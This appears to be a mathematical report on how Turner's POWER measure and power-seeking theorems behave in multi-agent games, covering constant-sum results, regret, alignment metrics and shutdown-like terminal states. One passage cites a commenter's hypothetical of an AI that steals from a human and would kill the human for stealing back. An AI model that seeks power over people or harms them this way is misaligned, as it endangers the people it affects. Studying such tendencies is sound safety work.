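Matching pennies is an example of how the players' POWERs change. Player 1 always wants the two coins to match, and player 2 always wants them to differ. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Each player has only one goal, so calculating POWER requires no averaging over goals.

If player 2 shows heads with probability q, player 1 expects 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. Player 1 can choose whichever is positive, so its POWER is |2q − 1|. If player 1 shows heads with probability p, player 2's POWER is |2p − 1| by the same reasoning. The sum is

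|2p − 1| + |2q − 1|

If player 2 mixes evenly, q is 1/2 and the sum is just |2p − 1|.

| Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Player 1's POWER | Player 2's POWER | Sum | Player 1's regret | Player 2's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
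| 50% | 60% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| always | 60% | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

When both players always show heads, player 1 wins every time. Both still have a POWER of 1, because player 1 already wins and player 2 could win every time by switching to tails. When both mix evenly, neither can improve and their POWER sums to 0.

Player 1's POWER depends only on q, the probability that player 2 shows heads, and player 2's depends only on p, the probability that player 1 does. If player 2 shows heads half the time and player 1 switches from showing heads 75% of the time to 50%, player 2's POWER falls from 0.5 to 0, but player 1's stays at 0.

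### What it means to play better

In a comment below the post, Stavrianos wrote that improving your actions doesn't affect your own POWER but lowers your opponents'. The claim about your own POWER is always true in a one-round game, because σ_i does not appear in the formula for POWER(i, σ). Whether the claim about your opponents is true depends on what "improving" means.

For a two-player zero-sum game, Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, describes the usual measure of how good a strategy is. Its exploitability is the value of the game to the player minus the worst result the strategy can have. We can combine this with the definition of POWER. The opponent's best response holds the player to that worst result, so

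opponent's POWER = opponent's value of the game + exploitability of the player's strategy

A player who becomes less exploitable therefore lowers the opponent's POWER by exactly the same amount.

A player can also improve by earning more against its current opponent, but this can instead raise the opponent's POWER. In the last two rows of the table, player 2 shows heads 60% of the time. Player 1's best response is to always show heads, which raises its expected reward from 0 to 0.2. But this makes player 1 completely predictable, so player 2's POWER rises from 0 to 1.

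The formula for the opponent's POWER shows that, in a fixed two-player zero-sum game, player 1's POWER can rise only if player 2 becomes more exploitable, which does not change player 2's own POWER. In equilibrium, each player's POWER equals the value of the game to that player, which depends only on the rules. One player's gain in POWER can therefore exactly match the other's loss only if the situation itself changes.

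For example, suppose player 1 gets a mirror that shows player 2's coin before player 1 chooses. If both play well, player 1's POWER rises from 0 to 1 and player 2's falls from 0 to −1.

### Objections to the result

Adam Shimi, a commenter on the post, found the result obvious. If one player plays better in a zero-sum game, he wrote, the others have less room to get what they want, and neither the definition nor the theorem had given him any new insight. Turner replied that people had also found instrumental convergence intuitive before anyone proved formal results about it. He was excited to have a proof of the intuitive conclusion that uses a notion of power mirroring the one in the single-agent theorems.

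Shimi then reread the proof and saw that he had missed the role of the fixed strategies, which allow several players to have high POWER at once. He said this made him a bit more excited about the formalism, but that having to infer those strategies was a new and complex problem.

The proof is short, and Wang and colleagues' version without types shows that the central inequality wasn't new. But Shimi's intuition about better play holds only if "better" means less exploitable, so the formal definition adds something.

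Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that the players' total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays. This seemed to him close to claiming that everyone would be better off if everyone played poorly, which can't be true in a zero-sum game. He suggested that Turner might answer that power is different from utility, and proposed "useful power", a player's share of the total. Turner replied that this would be misleading because it would turn a quantity whose sum varies into one whose sum is constant. He argued that better play means less exploitability and therefore less total POWER, and that naive intuitions about power are wrong here, but Kokotajlo was not persuaded.

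The regret identity supports Turner on the mathematics. Poor play increases total POWER by the rewards that players could have had but missed. The rewards they actually receive still add up to c, so the theorem doesn't imply that a group benefits from playing badly. Kokotajlo's complaint still applies to the everyday word "power", since few people would call two beginners more powerful than two grandmasters.

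Another problem with his proposed share is that it changes when we add a constant to every reward. Take matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth −1, and suppose player 1 always shows heads while player 2 mixes evenly. The POWERs are 0 and 1, so player 2 has the whole total. If we add 1 to every reward and then halve it, a win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0. The game is strategically the same, but the POWERs are now 1/2 and 1, so player 2's share is two thirds. In equilibrium, the POWERs in the original version total 0, so the shares are undefined.

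### Power-scarcity

Stavrianos drew a general principle for multi-agent games from the theorem and named it power-scarcity: "gaining POWER tends to come at the expense of another player losing POWER." When a commenter asked whether it holds in games that aren't constant-sum, he answered that this was a conjecture. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, a follow-up post from June 2021, describes the constant-sum theorem as one limiting case of a wider relationship.

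The theorem does not establish the principle even for constant-sum games, where one player can gain POWER without the other losing any. In matching pennies, player 1 gains POWER whenever player 2 becomes more predictable, while player 2's POWER stays the same. But the regret identity implies a limited form of scarcity for two players, which Stavrianos and Turner did not derive. Suppose a change of situation leaves c the same and raises player 1's POWER by g, and the total regret afterwards is ε. Total POWER was at least c before the change and is c + ε after it, so it has risen by at most ε. Player 2's POWER must therefore have fallen by at least g − ε.

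With the mirror, player 1's POWER rises by 1. Suppose player 1 carelessly misreads the mirror 10% of the time, whichever side player 2 shows. Player 1 then averages 0.8, so its regret is 0.2, and player 2 can do no better than −0.8. If both players started from an even mix, player 2 has lost 0.8, the minimum loss the bound requires (1 − 0.2). In the discussion with Shimi, Turner said his intuition was that one person's gain forces a loss on others "after 'some point'". For two players in a constant-sum game, that point comes, at the latest, when the gain exceeds the total regret.

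Stavrianos also suggested that POWER becomes increasingly scarce as agents get smarter and take the opportunities available to them. This holds if getting smarter brings the agents closer to equilibrium, but taking opportunities doesn't always make POWER scarcer. Suppose both players in matching pennies always show heads, then take turns switching to the best response. Player 2 switches to tails, player 1 follows, player 2 switches back to heads, and so on. Each switch turns a loss into a win for the player who makes it, yet the total POWER stays at 2.

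Ganzfried discusses two standard learning algorithms, fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization, which learn by playing repeatedly against themselves. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies each algorithm has used converges to a Nash equilibrium. With more than two players, this convergence is not guaranteed for either algorithm.

In Ganzfried's experiments with a simplified three-player poker game, counterfactual regret minimization did very well for the first several hundred rounds of learning and then became significantly worse. His own method ended with a largest individual regret of 0.0016. Poker without a fee for the house is zero-sum, so the three players' best-response values add up to the sum of their regrets, which must lie between 0.0016 and 0.0048. POWER can therefore be very close to constant-sum among well-trained players, but more training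 does not always bring it closer.

### Games that last many rounds

Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend their definition to stochastic games, in which the players move among states and each player's reward and the next state depend on everyone's actions. Turner thought this extension would make the definition a true generalisation of the single-agent results. For two players with exactly opposed goals, a much older theorem lets us take this step, although the 2021 post doesn't do so.

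Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced these games for two players with opposed rewards and a finite number of states and actions. At every step, the game has some chance of ending, which has the same effect as discounting later rewards. Shapley proved that every such game has a value. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Stochastic game* adds that both players have optimal stationary strategies, in which a player's choice depends only on the current state.

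Suppose player 1's reward function is drawn at random, player 2's is its exact negative, and both players follow Shapley's optimal strategies. For each reward function drawn, if a state s has value v(s) for player 1, it has value −v(s) for player 2. Their current rewards R(s) are also opposite, and the single-agent formula for POWER preserves this symmetry, so the two players' POWERs add up to zero in every state. If the game moves to a state where player 1 has more POWER, player 2 loses exactly as much as player 1 gains.

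If the players use other stationary strategies, each faces an ordinary MDP. The best value each player can attain from s is at least what that player actually gets. The actual values sum to zero, so the two POWERs sum to at least zero in every state. The excess is again the regret, now summed over future rounds and put on the scale of POWER.

Two players can play matching pennies forever in either of two rooms, only one of which has the mirror. With good play, both players have a POWER of 0 in the room without the mirror, scaled to the reward per round. In the room with the mirror, player 1 has a POWER of 1 and player 2 has −1. Player 1 seeks POWER by choosing the room with the mirror, which raises its POWER by 1 and lowers player 2's by 1. But if player 2 always shows heads in either room, and player 1 would toss a coin in the room without the mirror, then player 1 has a POWER of 1 in both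 rooms, since it could always show heads. Choosing the room with the mirror then adds nothing to player 1's POWER, but still lowers player 2's from 0 to −1.

One player's gain in POWER still exactly equals the other's loss when the players become very patient, the case that the broadest single-agent theorems cover. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) reports that Mertens and Neyman proved in 1982 that a zero-sum stochastic game has a value equal to the limit of its discounted values. If the two players' values cancel out at every discount rate, they also cancel out in the limit.

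Games that are not zero-sum still have equilibria when players discount future rewards (*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, 2026), but in these games the ambiguity seen in Chicken can arise in any state.

### What the theorem assumes

If the players' goals are independent, the constant-sum condition leaves each player with a single fixed goal. Suppose player 1's type changes while the other players' types and everyone's actions stay the same. The other players' rewards don't change and the total must still be c, so player 1's reward can't change either. The same argument works for every player, so no player's reward depends on its type, and POWER no longer averages over different goals.

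The players' goals can vary only if they are correlated. The post's definition requires a constant sum for all combinations of types, but the proof needs it only for combinations that can occur. With two players, each possible goal of player 1 must come with exactly the opposite goal for player 2, so both players know which game they are playing. The single-agent theorems compare many possible goals without assuming anything about other agents' goals. In the discussion of the post, Stavrianos hoped for a general version that would cover an AI whose goals are roughly unrelated to human goals. The constant-sum theorem can't cover that case, because unrelated goals are not opposite.

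Having more than two players weakens the conflict in a different way. Wang and colleagues turn any game into a zero-sum game by adding a fictitious player who has only one action and whose reward is minus everyone else's total. Suppose we add this player to the coin game in which both players get 1 if the coins match. If both show heads, the POWERs are 1, 1 and −2. If both toss their coins, which is also an equilibrium, they are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The total is zero in both cases, but players 1 and 2 gain and lose POWER together. The theorem guarantees only that when one player has more POWER in one equilibrium than in another, the other players' combined POWER is lower by the same amount.

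Adding POWERs also assumes that one unit of player 1's reward is comparable to one unit of player 2's. If we multiply all of player 2's rewards in matching pennies by 10, player 2 keeps the same preferences and best responses. But the rewards now add up to −9 when the coins match and 9 when they differ, so the game is no longer constant-sum. The mirror would give player 1 one unit of POWER and take ten from player 2. If the rewards are amounts of money or shares of the same territory, a common unit exists. In other cases, the modeller has to choose one. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) studies games without numerical utilities, where regret in the usual sense is not available. One alternative it considers is the distance from a player's strategy to the nearest best response. This distance is enough to identify an equilibrium, but it doesn't let us add POWERs.

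The theorem does not predict what agents will do. The strategy profile σ is an input, and the result holds whether the players chose their strategies carefully or at random. In a one-round game, a player's actions cannot change its own POWER, so it cannot seek POWER. In the version with two rooms, player 1 can seek POWER, but the theorem doesn't imply that most goals would lead it to do so.

The earlier warning that a training reward need not become an agent's goal applies here too. Turner later added a stronger version to his own copy of the post, arguing that a reward signal often acts more like a setting for how strongly each training example changes the system. The type t_i in the theorem therefore has to represent a player's actual goal.

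## What happens to POWER when goals are partly shared?

Players' goals are rarely exactly opposed or identical. Colleagues on a project may all want it to succeed but disagree about what matters most in it. In 2021 Stavrianos hoped that a single relationship would predict how scarce POWER is from a measure of the correlation between the players' reward functions. At one end of the range are constant-sum games, where total POWER is fixed in equilibrium, and at the other are common-payoff games, where he expected total POWER to be as high as possible.

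### Total POWER outside constant-sum games

Only the last line of the proof for constant-sum games uses the constant sum. The rest holds in every game and gives an identity:

Σ POWER(i, σ) = Σ expected reward_i + Σ regret_i

In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's POWER | Player 2's POWER | Total POWER | Total reward | Total regret |
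|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 5 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| cooperates | defects | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Player 1's best reply is always to defect, so its POWER is 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. When both players cooperate, each has a POWER of 5 because it could exploit the other. Like two drivers who both intend to swerve in Chicken, they can't both use this POWER at once. Their POWER totals 10, but they can earn at most 6 together. High total POWER can therefore mean that the players are vulnerable to each other.

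Regret also has a different meaning here. The beginners at the chessboard had regret because they made mistakes, but two cooperators may have it because they choose not to exploit each other, and the identity doesn't separate these causes.

The limited form of scarcity found in constant-sum games extends to games with partly shared goals. If a change of situation raises player 1's POWER by g in a two-player game, player 2's POWER must fall unless the sum of total reward and total regret rises by at least g. Outside constant-sum games, total reward can rise, so both players may gain POWER.

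Suppose we change matching pennies so that both players get 1 if their coins match and 0 otherwise. If both toss their coins, each has a POWER of 1/2. If player 1 gets a mirror and copies player 2's coin, the coins always match, and both players' POWER rises to 1. In the original game, the same mirror lowered player 2's POWER by 1.

### Identical goals

Stavrianos suspected that if all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the sum of their best-case POWERs, the values they would have if everyone else helped them.

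A small coordination game is a counterexample. Both players get 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, in which each player has a POWER of 1 but a best-case POWER of 2. In a worse equilibrium, each player chooses B with probability 1/3 and has a POWER of 2/3.

The conjecture is true if the players coordinate on the best outcome, here both choosing B. Each then gets 2, the highest reward in the game, so each player's POWER is exactly 2. If the players might have any of several shared goals, they must coordinate on the best outcome for each goal. Daniele De Luca's *Mapping Power Relations* builds this kind of coordination into its framework by ruling out any equilibrium that another equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the others. That removes the two worse equilibria of the coordination game, but it's an extra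 assumption.

Reaching the best-case total POWER doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the game where both players want a match, if one shows heads and the other tails, each has their best-case POWER because they could get 1 by switching, but both get 0. Reaching the best-case total also doesn't show that the players' goals are aligned. The prisoner's dilemma reaches its best-case total of 10 at mutual cooperation, although the players' interests conflict.

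### The search for an alignment metric

Stavrianos and Turner's follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, tries to define alignment first and then relate it to POWER. They wanted a number, or a list of numbers, that is highest for common-payoff games and lowest for constant-sum games. It should also behave consistently when the payoffs are rescaled or a constant is added to them, since neither changes the players' preferences. A stronger version of this last criterion allows a different rescaling for each player.

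Global metrics depend only on the game, while local metrics also depend on the strategies the players use. A local metric is easier to define because it can ignore everything the players are unlikely to do. A rule that picks a strategy profile for each game can turn a local metric into a global one.

Their first candidates were the sum of the players' payoffs and the covariance between them. The sum is constant in constant-sum games, as they wanted, but in other games it varies with the outcome. Covariance is negative in matching pennies when the players mix, but zero in any game when no player's strategy involves chance, because the payoffs then don't vary.

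They had more success with two inequalities:

total reward in the actual outcome ≤ highest total reward in any outcome ≤ sum of each player's highest reward

The gap on the left is what the players lose by failing to coordinate on the highest total. The gap on the right exists because no single outcome is best for every player. Stavrianos and Turner define α as minus this gap, so α is zero if some outcome is best for everyone and negative otherwise. The table compares α with the correlation between the players' payoffs when all four outcomes of a game are equally likely.

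| Game | Highest total reward | Sum of each player's highest reward | α | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (3, 0, 5, 1) | 6 | 10 | −4 | −0.69 |
| Chicken | 6 | 8 | −2 | 0.1 |
| Coordination on A or B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

When each player has one known goal, nobody's POWER can exceed their highest reward in the game, so total POWER is at most the highest total reward minus α. If the players reach the outcome with the highest total reward, their total regret is therefore at most −α. In the prisoner's dilemma, total regret at mutual cooperation is 4, which is exactly −α. If α is zero, some outcome gives every player their best-case POWER at once, which extends the true version of the conjecture to games whose payoffs aren't identical.

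But this is only an upper limit. In the coordination game, α is 0 and the correlation is 1 whatever the players do, while total POWER is 4/3, 2 or 4 depending on the equilibrium. So we can't predict total POWER in such a game from a global metric without assuming which equilibrium the players reach.

α has other problems as well. Stavrianos and Turner noted that adding one implausible but hugely beneficial outcome, such as winning the lottery, can change it drastically. It also depends on the units. If we multiply player 2's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma by 10, α goes from −4 to −5, and the outcome with the highest total is now the one in which player 2 exploits player 1. And matching pennies and Chicken both have an α of −2, although Chicken has an outcome that both drivers prefer to a crash and matching pennies has nothing of the kind.

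Stavrianos and Turner did not claim to have found the right metric. They ended with a list of basic questions they could not answer, including how this work relates to the scarcity of POWER.

### Aligned goals or helpful behaviour?

Turner also put the problem to forum readers in *Open problem: how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal-form games?* (2021). He asked what information, beyond a table of payoffs, one needs to measure alignment. One reply was to use the correlation between payoffs.

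Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure of how well player B's strategy serves player A. Given A's strategy, the score is 0 if B gives A the lowest payoff it could, 1 if it gives A the highest, and scales linearly in between. A cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma scores 1 and a defector 0. B's own goal doesn't enter the formula, so an opponent who loses on purpose in a zero-sum game also scores 1. The score can be undefined in equilibrium. In matching pennies, if A tosses a coin, B's choice makes no difference to A's expected payoff, and the formula divides zero by zero. To avoid this, Kosoy suggested letting B choose after seeing A's strategy.

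Another commenter objected that this describes whether an outcome is favourable, whereas alignment is a property of agents and their incentives. A third commenter's example illustrates the difference. Suppose an AI can steal from a human, gaining 2 and costing the human 10, and would kill the human for stealing from it. The AI steals and the human doesn't. If the human becomes as strong as the AI and can steal on the same terms, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which some theories of rational decision recommend that two similar reasoners cooperate. If both follow such a theory, neither steals, and a metric based on behaviour would count the AI as aligned, although its goals are the same and only the human's power has changed.

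### Splitting a game into shared and opposed parts

Another approach splits the game into a zero-sum game and a game with identical payoffs, instead of choosing a single number. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) notes that any game is the sum of two such games. For two players, the identical part gives both players the average of their payoffs, and the zero-sum part gives each player the difference between their own payoff and that average.

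In the prisoner's dilemma above, the shared part gives each player 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one defects and 1 if both defect. The opposed part gives a lone defector 2.5 and the cooperator −2.5, and is otherwise zero. Against a cooperator, defecting lowers a player's shared payoff by 0.5 but raises the opposed payoff by 2.5, for a net gain of 2.

Total POWER doesn't split in the same way. When both cooperate, each player has a POWER of 3 in the shared part and 2.5 in the opposed part, for a sum of 5.5. But each player's POWER in the full game is only 5, because a player can't cooperate in one part and defect in the other.

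The split also mixes incentives with payoffs that a player's own choice can't affect, which game theorists call "nonstrategic". Suppose a sponsor pays player 1 a bonus of 10 whenever player 2 cooperates. Player 1's incentive to defect is unchanged, but its POWER against a cooperator rises from 5 to 15. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* favours a decomposition that separates out nonstrategic payoffs, and the four-part decomposition in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) also has a nonstrategic component. POWER includes these payoffs because it measures how well a player can do, regardless of who causes the outcome.

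### Alignment and capability

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) treats alignment and capability as separate quantities. In its games, several humans each delegate their decisions to their own AI agent. An agent can fail to serve its human, or the agents can fail to work well together. Either failure can come from differing goals or a lack of ability, so there are four measures.

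Their measure of how well the agents' goals agree compares each agent's payoffs with the group's total, after putting the payoffs on a common scale. They prove that this measure limits the gap between the best average payoff the group can reach and the average if everyone got their favourite outcome. That gap is −α divided by the number of players. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a route worth 6 and a route worth 2. If both take the same route, the penalty is 3 on the better route and 2 on the other. The best average they can reach is 4, but it would be 6 if each car could have the better route to itself.

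An agent's individual capability measures where its payoff falls between the worst (0) and the best (1) it could get, given what the others do. This equals 1 minus its regret, when regret is scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gets 3, the worst it could do, when it could have got 5 by defecting. Its individual capability is therefore 0, but the pair's collective capability is 1 because they reach the highest total payoff. Together, the two measures distinguish this kind of restraint from a mistake, which the POWER identity can't do.

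Sourbut and colleagues also prove that there are two-player games in which each agent serves its human perfectly and the agents' goals are arbitrarily close to identical, yet the only equilibrium is almost as bad as possible. Total POWER equals total reward in equilibrium, so it is also almost as low as possible. This result counts against the smooth relationship Stavrianos hoped for.

The traveller's dilemma shows how this can happen. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, and α is −2. If both name 100, each gets 100 but could get 101 by naming 99, so total POWER is 202. But at every number above 2, each player has a reason to undercut the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Total POWER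 there is 4, and both players have less POWER than when they both name 100.

In random games with about ten outcomes, Sourbut and colleagues found that the humans did better on average as any one of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in small games.

### How much sharing makes cooperation rational?

Some researchers measure how cooperative a game is by how much its payoffs must change before selfish players would cooperate. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) let players commit in advance to giving each other a fixed share of their rewards. A game's symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while cooperation is still the best choice whatever the others do.

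For the prisoner's dilemma above, this level is 0.6. If each player keeps 60% of its reward and gives 40% to the other, a lone defector keeps 3 of its 5, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation, so it gains nothing by defecting. Each player's POWER at mutual cooperation falls from 5 to 3, and total POWER falls from 10 to 6, while total reward stays at 6. Sharing removes the POWER that came from being able to exploit the other player.

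In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to games with many rounds. They train agents to be selfish, then gradually make them share more and look for the point where the group does as well as it can. In one seven-agent environment, the group's average reward was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29%. More sharing brought no further improvement. At 29%, an agent weights its own reward about two and a half times as heavily as any other agent's.

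*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) defines a game's "selfishness level" as the smallest multiple of the total reward that must be added to every player's payoff to make the best outcome an equilibrium. It is 2 for this prisoner's dilemma and 0 for the coordination game, where choosing B together is already an equilibrium, even though the players may settle on A. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) similarly calculates how much altruism makes cooperation rational in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken.

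In *Mapping Power Relations*, De Luca lets each player be selfish, altruistic or hostile to any degree. His index of reciprocity averages these attitudes, weighted by each player's payoff under them. A prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1 scores 0.68 for negative reciprocity, meaning that the players' average attitudes are hostile. A coordination game in which the players prefer different meeting points scores 0.38 for positive reciprocity.

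Correlation, the measure Stavrianos first had in mind, is still in use. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) defines incentive alignment as the average correlation between the agents' extra training rewards over an episode. Harris and Suo also varied the correlation between two agents' goals in their experiments, but they measured POWER directly instead of predicting it from a formula.

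## Which single-agent theorems still hold when other agents are present?

The power-seeking theorems show which actions most goals favour for a lone agent. The results on total POWER don't show this for games, because they only compare how well several players could do. Whether the theorems carry over to a game depends mainly on whether the other players would behave differently if the agent had a different goal. If the other players would behave the same way, the theorems apply unchanged. Otherwise the theorems can fail, and in the Left/Right example the power-seeking tendency can reverse.

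### When the others' behaviour is fixed

If every other player follows a stationary policy, the ordinary MDP that player 1 then faces is called the induced MDP. If player 1 takes action a in state s, the probability of reaching state s′ is

T₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here b is the other players' joint action, π(b | s) is the probability that they choose it in state s, T is the game's transition rule, and Σ sums over all b. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives this as an exact result and adds that player 1's optimal policy in the induced MDP is its best response to the other players.

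In one of his examples, two players alternate between two rooms regardless of their actions, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. They play matching pennies in the first room. In the second, player 1's first action gives it 0 or 3 and its second gives it 2 or −1, depending on player 2's choice, and player 2 gets the negative of player 1's reward. If both play optimally, player 1's expected discounted return starting from the first room is 4.74.

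If player 2 chooses its first action 25% of the time in both rooms, player 1's two actions are worth −0.5 and 0.5 in the first room, and 2.25 and −0.25 in the second. When player 1 always takes the better action, V₁ = 0.5 + 0.9V₂ and V₂ = 2.25 + 0.9V₁, so it can get about 13.29 from the first room onward.

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for finite MDPs, including stochastic ones, so the theorems also cover induced MDPs. We draw this conclusion ourselves, but it follows in one step from published results. Their Pac-Man example already relies on it, since the ghosts are part of the environment's fixed rules and only Pac-Man's reward function varies.

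This argument holds only under three conditions. First, rewards must depend only on the state, as they do in the theorems. A player's reward in a game may depend on everyone's actions, but we can handle this by adding a separate state for each joint outcome. Second, if the others remember the past, their memories must be part of the state, and player 1 must be able to observe them. Garrido-Merchán notes that hidden memories make player 1's problem partially observable, which Turner and colleagues' proofs don't cover. Third, the others must not be learning. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) points out that the averaged MDP is well defined only while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

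### The others can remove the symmetry

The theorems require one set of options to contain a copy of another, and in a game that copy must exist in the induced MDP. Suppose Left leads to two terminals and Right leads to three, by routes of equal length. For a patient lone agent, Right is optimal for 3/5 of the reward assignments. But if player 2 always blocks access to two of the three terminals on the right, the induced MDP has two terminals on the left and one on the right. By the same theorem, Left is then optimal more often, for 2/3 of the assignments.

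Another player's random errors can remove the copy altogether. In the original example, with A on the left and B and C on the right, suppose player 1 goes Right and asks for B or C, but player 2 mistakenly sends player 1 to the wrong one 10% of the time. Each request then leads to a 90/10 mixture of B and C, and no relabelling of states turns the certainty of reaching A into such a mixture.

The theorem no longer applies, and its conclusion is also false. Suppose the three rewards are 10, 9.5 and 0. Left is better if A has 10, and also if A has 9.5, because asking for the terminal with 10 is then worth only 9. Right is therefore better in only two of the six assignments. A claim about "most" goals has to hold in every orbit, so this orbit refutes it.

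However, the average tendency changes little. With independent uniform rewards, Right is still better for about 63% of goals, compared with 67% if the doorkeeper never makes a mistake. Turner and colleagues anticipated that irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement hard to satisfy, and left "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

### When another player chooses

Now let player 2 choose the terminal state after player 1 goes Right. The rewards at A, B and C are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and player 1 is patient. The calculations below were done for this report.

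If player 2 shares player 1's goal, player 2 goes to whichever of B and C has the higher reward, as player 1 would if it chose alone. The single-agent figures therefore still hold. Right is better for 2/3 of assignments, and POWER at the fork is 2/3.

Player 2's choice may be unrelated to player 1's goal. For example, player 2 may always go to B. Going right is then better for player 1 when B's reward is higher than A's, which is true for half of the reward assignments. POWER at the fork is 1/2, the average of a single draw.

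If player 2 is hostile and knows player 1's goal, player 2 moves to whichever of B and C has the lower reward. Going right is then better for player 1 only if A has the lowest reward of the three, which is true for 1/3 of reward assignments. POWER at the fork is the expected value of the lower of B's and C's rewards. The chance that both rewards exceed x is (1 − x)², and integrating this from 0 to 1 gives a POWER of 1/3.

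| Player 2 | Value of going Right | Assignments that favour Right | POWER at the fork | POWER at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares player 1's goal | higher of B and C | 4 of 6 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Always goes to B | B | 3 of 6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Is hostile and knows the goal | lower of B and C | 2 of 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below any value v in that range is v. This is why the share of assignments equals POWER at the fork in every row. With a hostile player 2, Left is better for most goals and also leads to more POWER. If A represents shutdown, then for two thirds of goals, shutdown is better than letting an opponent decide where the agent ends up.

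Player 2 may also choose by tossing a coin, which makes its choice unrelated to the goal. Right is then worth the average of B and C. Its POWER is still 1/2, and it is still better for half of uniformly drawn goals. But whether Left or Right is better for "most" goals depends on the rewards. Left is better in four of the six ways to assign rewards of 10, 6 and 0 to A, B and C, while Right is better in four of the six when the rewards are 10, 4 and 0.

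### Options count only if the agent controls them

The fork leads to the same two terminal states in all three cases, so the number of reachable states doesn't determine the tendency. A terminal state adds to player 1's POWER only if player 1 can end up there when its goal favours that state.

Player 1 can have this control even if player 2 is unhelpful. Suppose the doorkeeper always does the opposite of what player 1 asks. Player 1 can reach B by asking for C, so it still gets whichever terminal is better, and its POWER is 2/3. Because the doorkeeper's policy is fixed, the single-agent theorems apply. The hostile player is different because it reacts to player 1's goal, whatever player 1 asks for.

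A hostile player who doesn't know player 1's goal also does no more harm than one who chooses at random. Suppose a hostile player 2 guesses which of B and C player 1 prefers and is right with probability h. Player 1 then gets the lower reward with probability h and the higher one otherwise, so POWER at the fork is (2 − h)/3. This is 1/2 if player 2 guesses blindly, and less than 1/2 if the guesses are better than chance.

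How much an opponent can take away also depends on what it controls. In the table below, Left still leads only to A, but Right leads to more terminals. Each fraction is both POWER at the fork and the share of reward assignments that favour Right.

| Terminals on the right | Player 1 chooses freely | Player 2 locks player 1's favourite | Player 2 chooses the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
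| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 4/5 | 1/10 |

An opponent who can lock only one door reverses the tendency when there are two terminals on the right, but not when there are four. If the opponent chooses the terminal instead, it gains from every extra one, so the largest set of outcomes is the worst place for player 1 to go.

Freezing everyone's policies after training doesn't restore the theorems. Suppose player 1 has rewards of 5 at A, 10 at B and 0 at C, and a hostile player 2 learns to go to C. If we then freeze both policies, player 2 always goes to C in the induced MDP, and Right is better for half of the assignments of these rewards to A, B and C. But for some of those assignments, player 2 would have learned to go to B instead. If we pair each assignment with the player 2 trained against it, Right is better for only a third.

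### Which steps of the proofs survive

The theorems are about optimal policies, but a game with several agents has no single optimal policy, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes. Some steps of the proofs still hold in such games.

The single-agent proofs assume that exchanging the rewards of two states changes only the agent's preferences. Suppose player 2 is hostile and the rewards are 10 at A, 5 at B and 0 at C, which favour Left. If the rewards at A and B are exchanged, a lone agent would go Right to reach the 10 at B. But player 2 would respond to Right by going to C, so Left is still better. Since Left is better both before and after the exchange, the counting argument no longer works.

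In an MDP, two sub-environments are similar if a relabelling matches the states and transitions of one to those of the other. In a game, the relabelling also has to match who makes each choice. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) defines a symmetry between games as a relabelling of actions that preserves payoffs and keeps each player's actions together, but lets it swap the players. For power-seeking, player 1 has to remain player 1. A fork where player 1 chooses and a fork where player 2 chooses have the same diagram of states and transitions, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about power-seeking.

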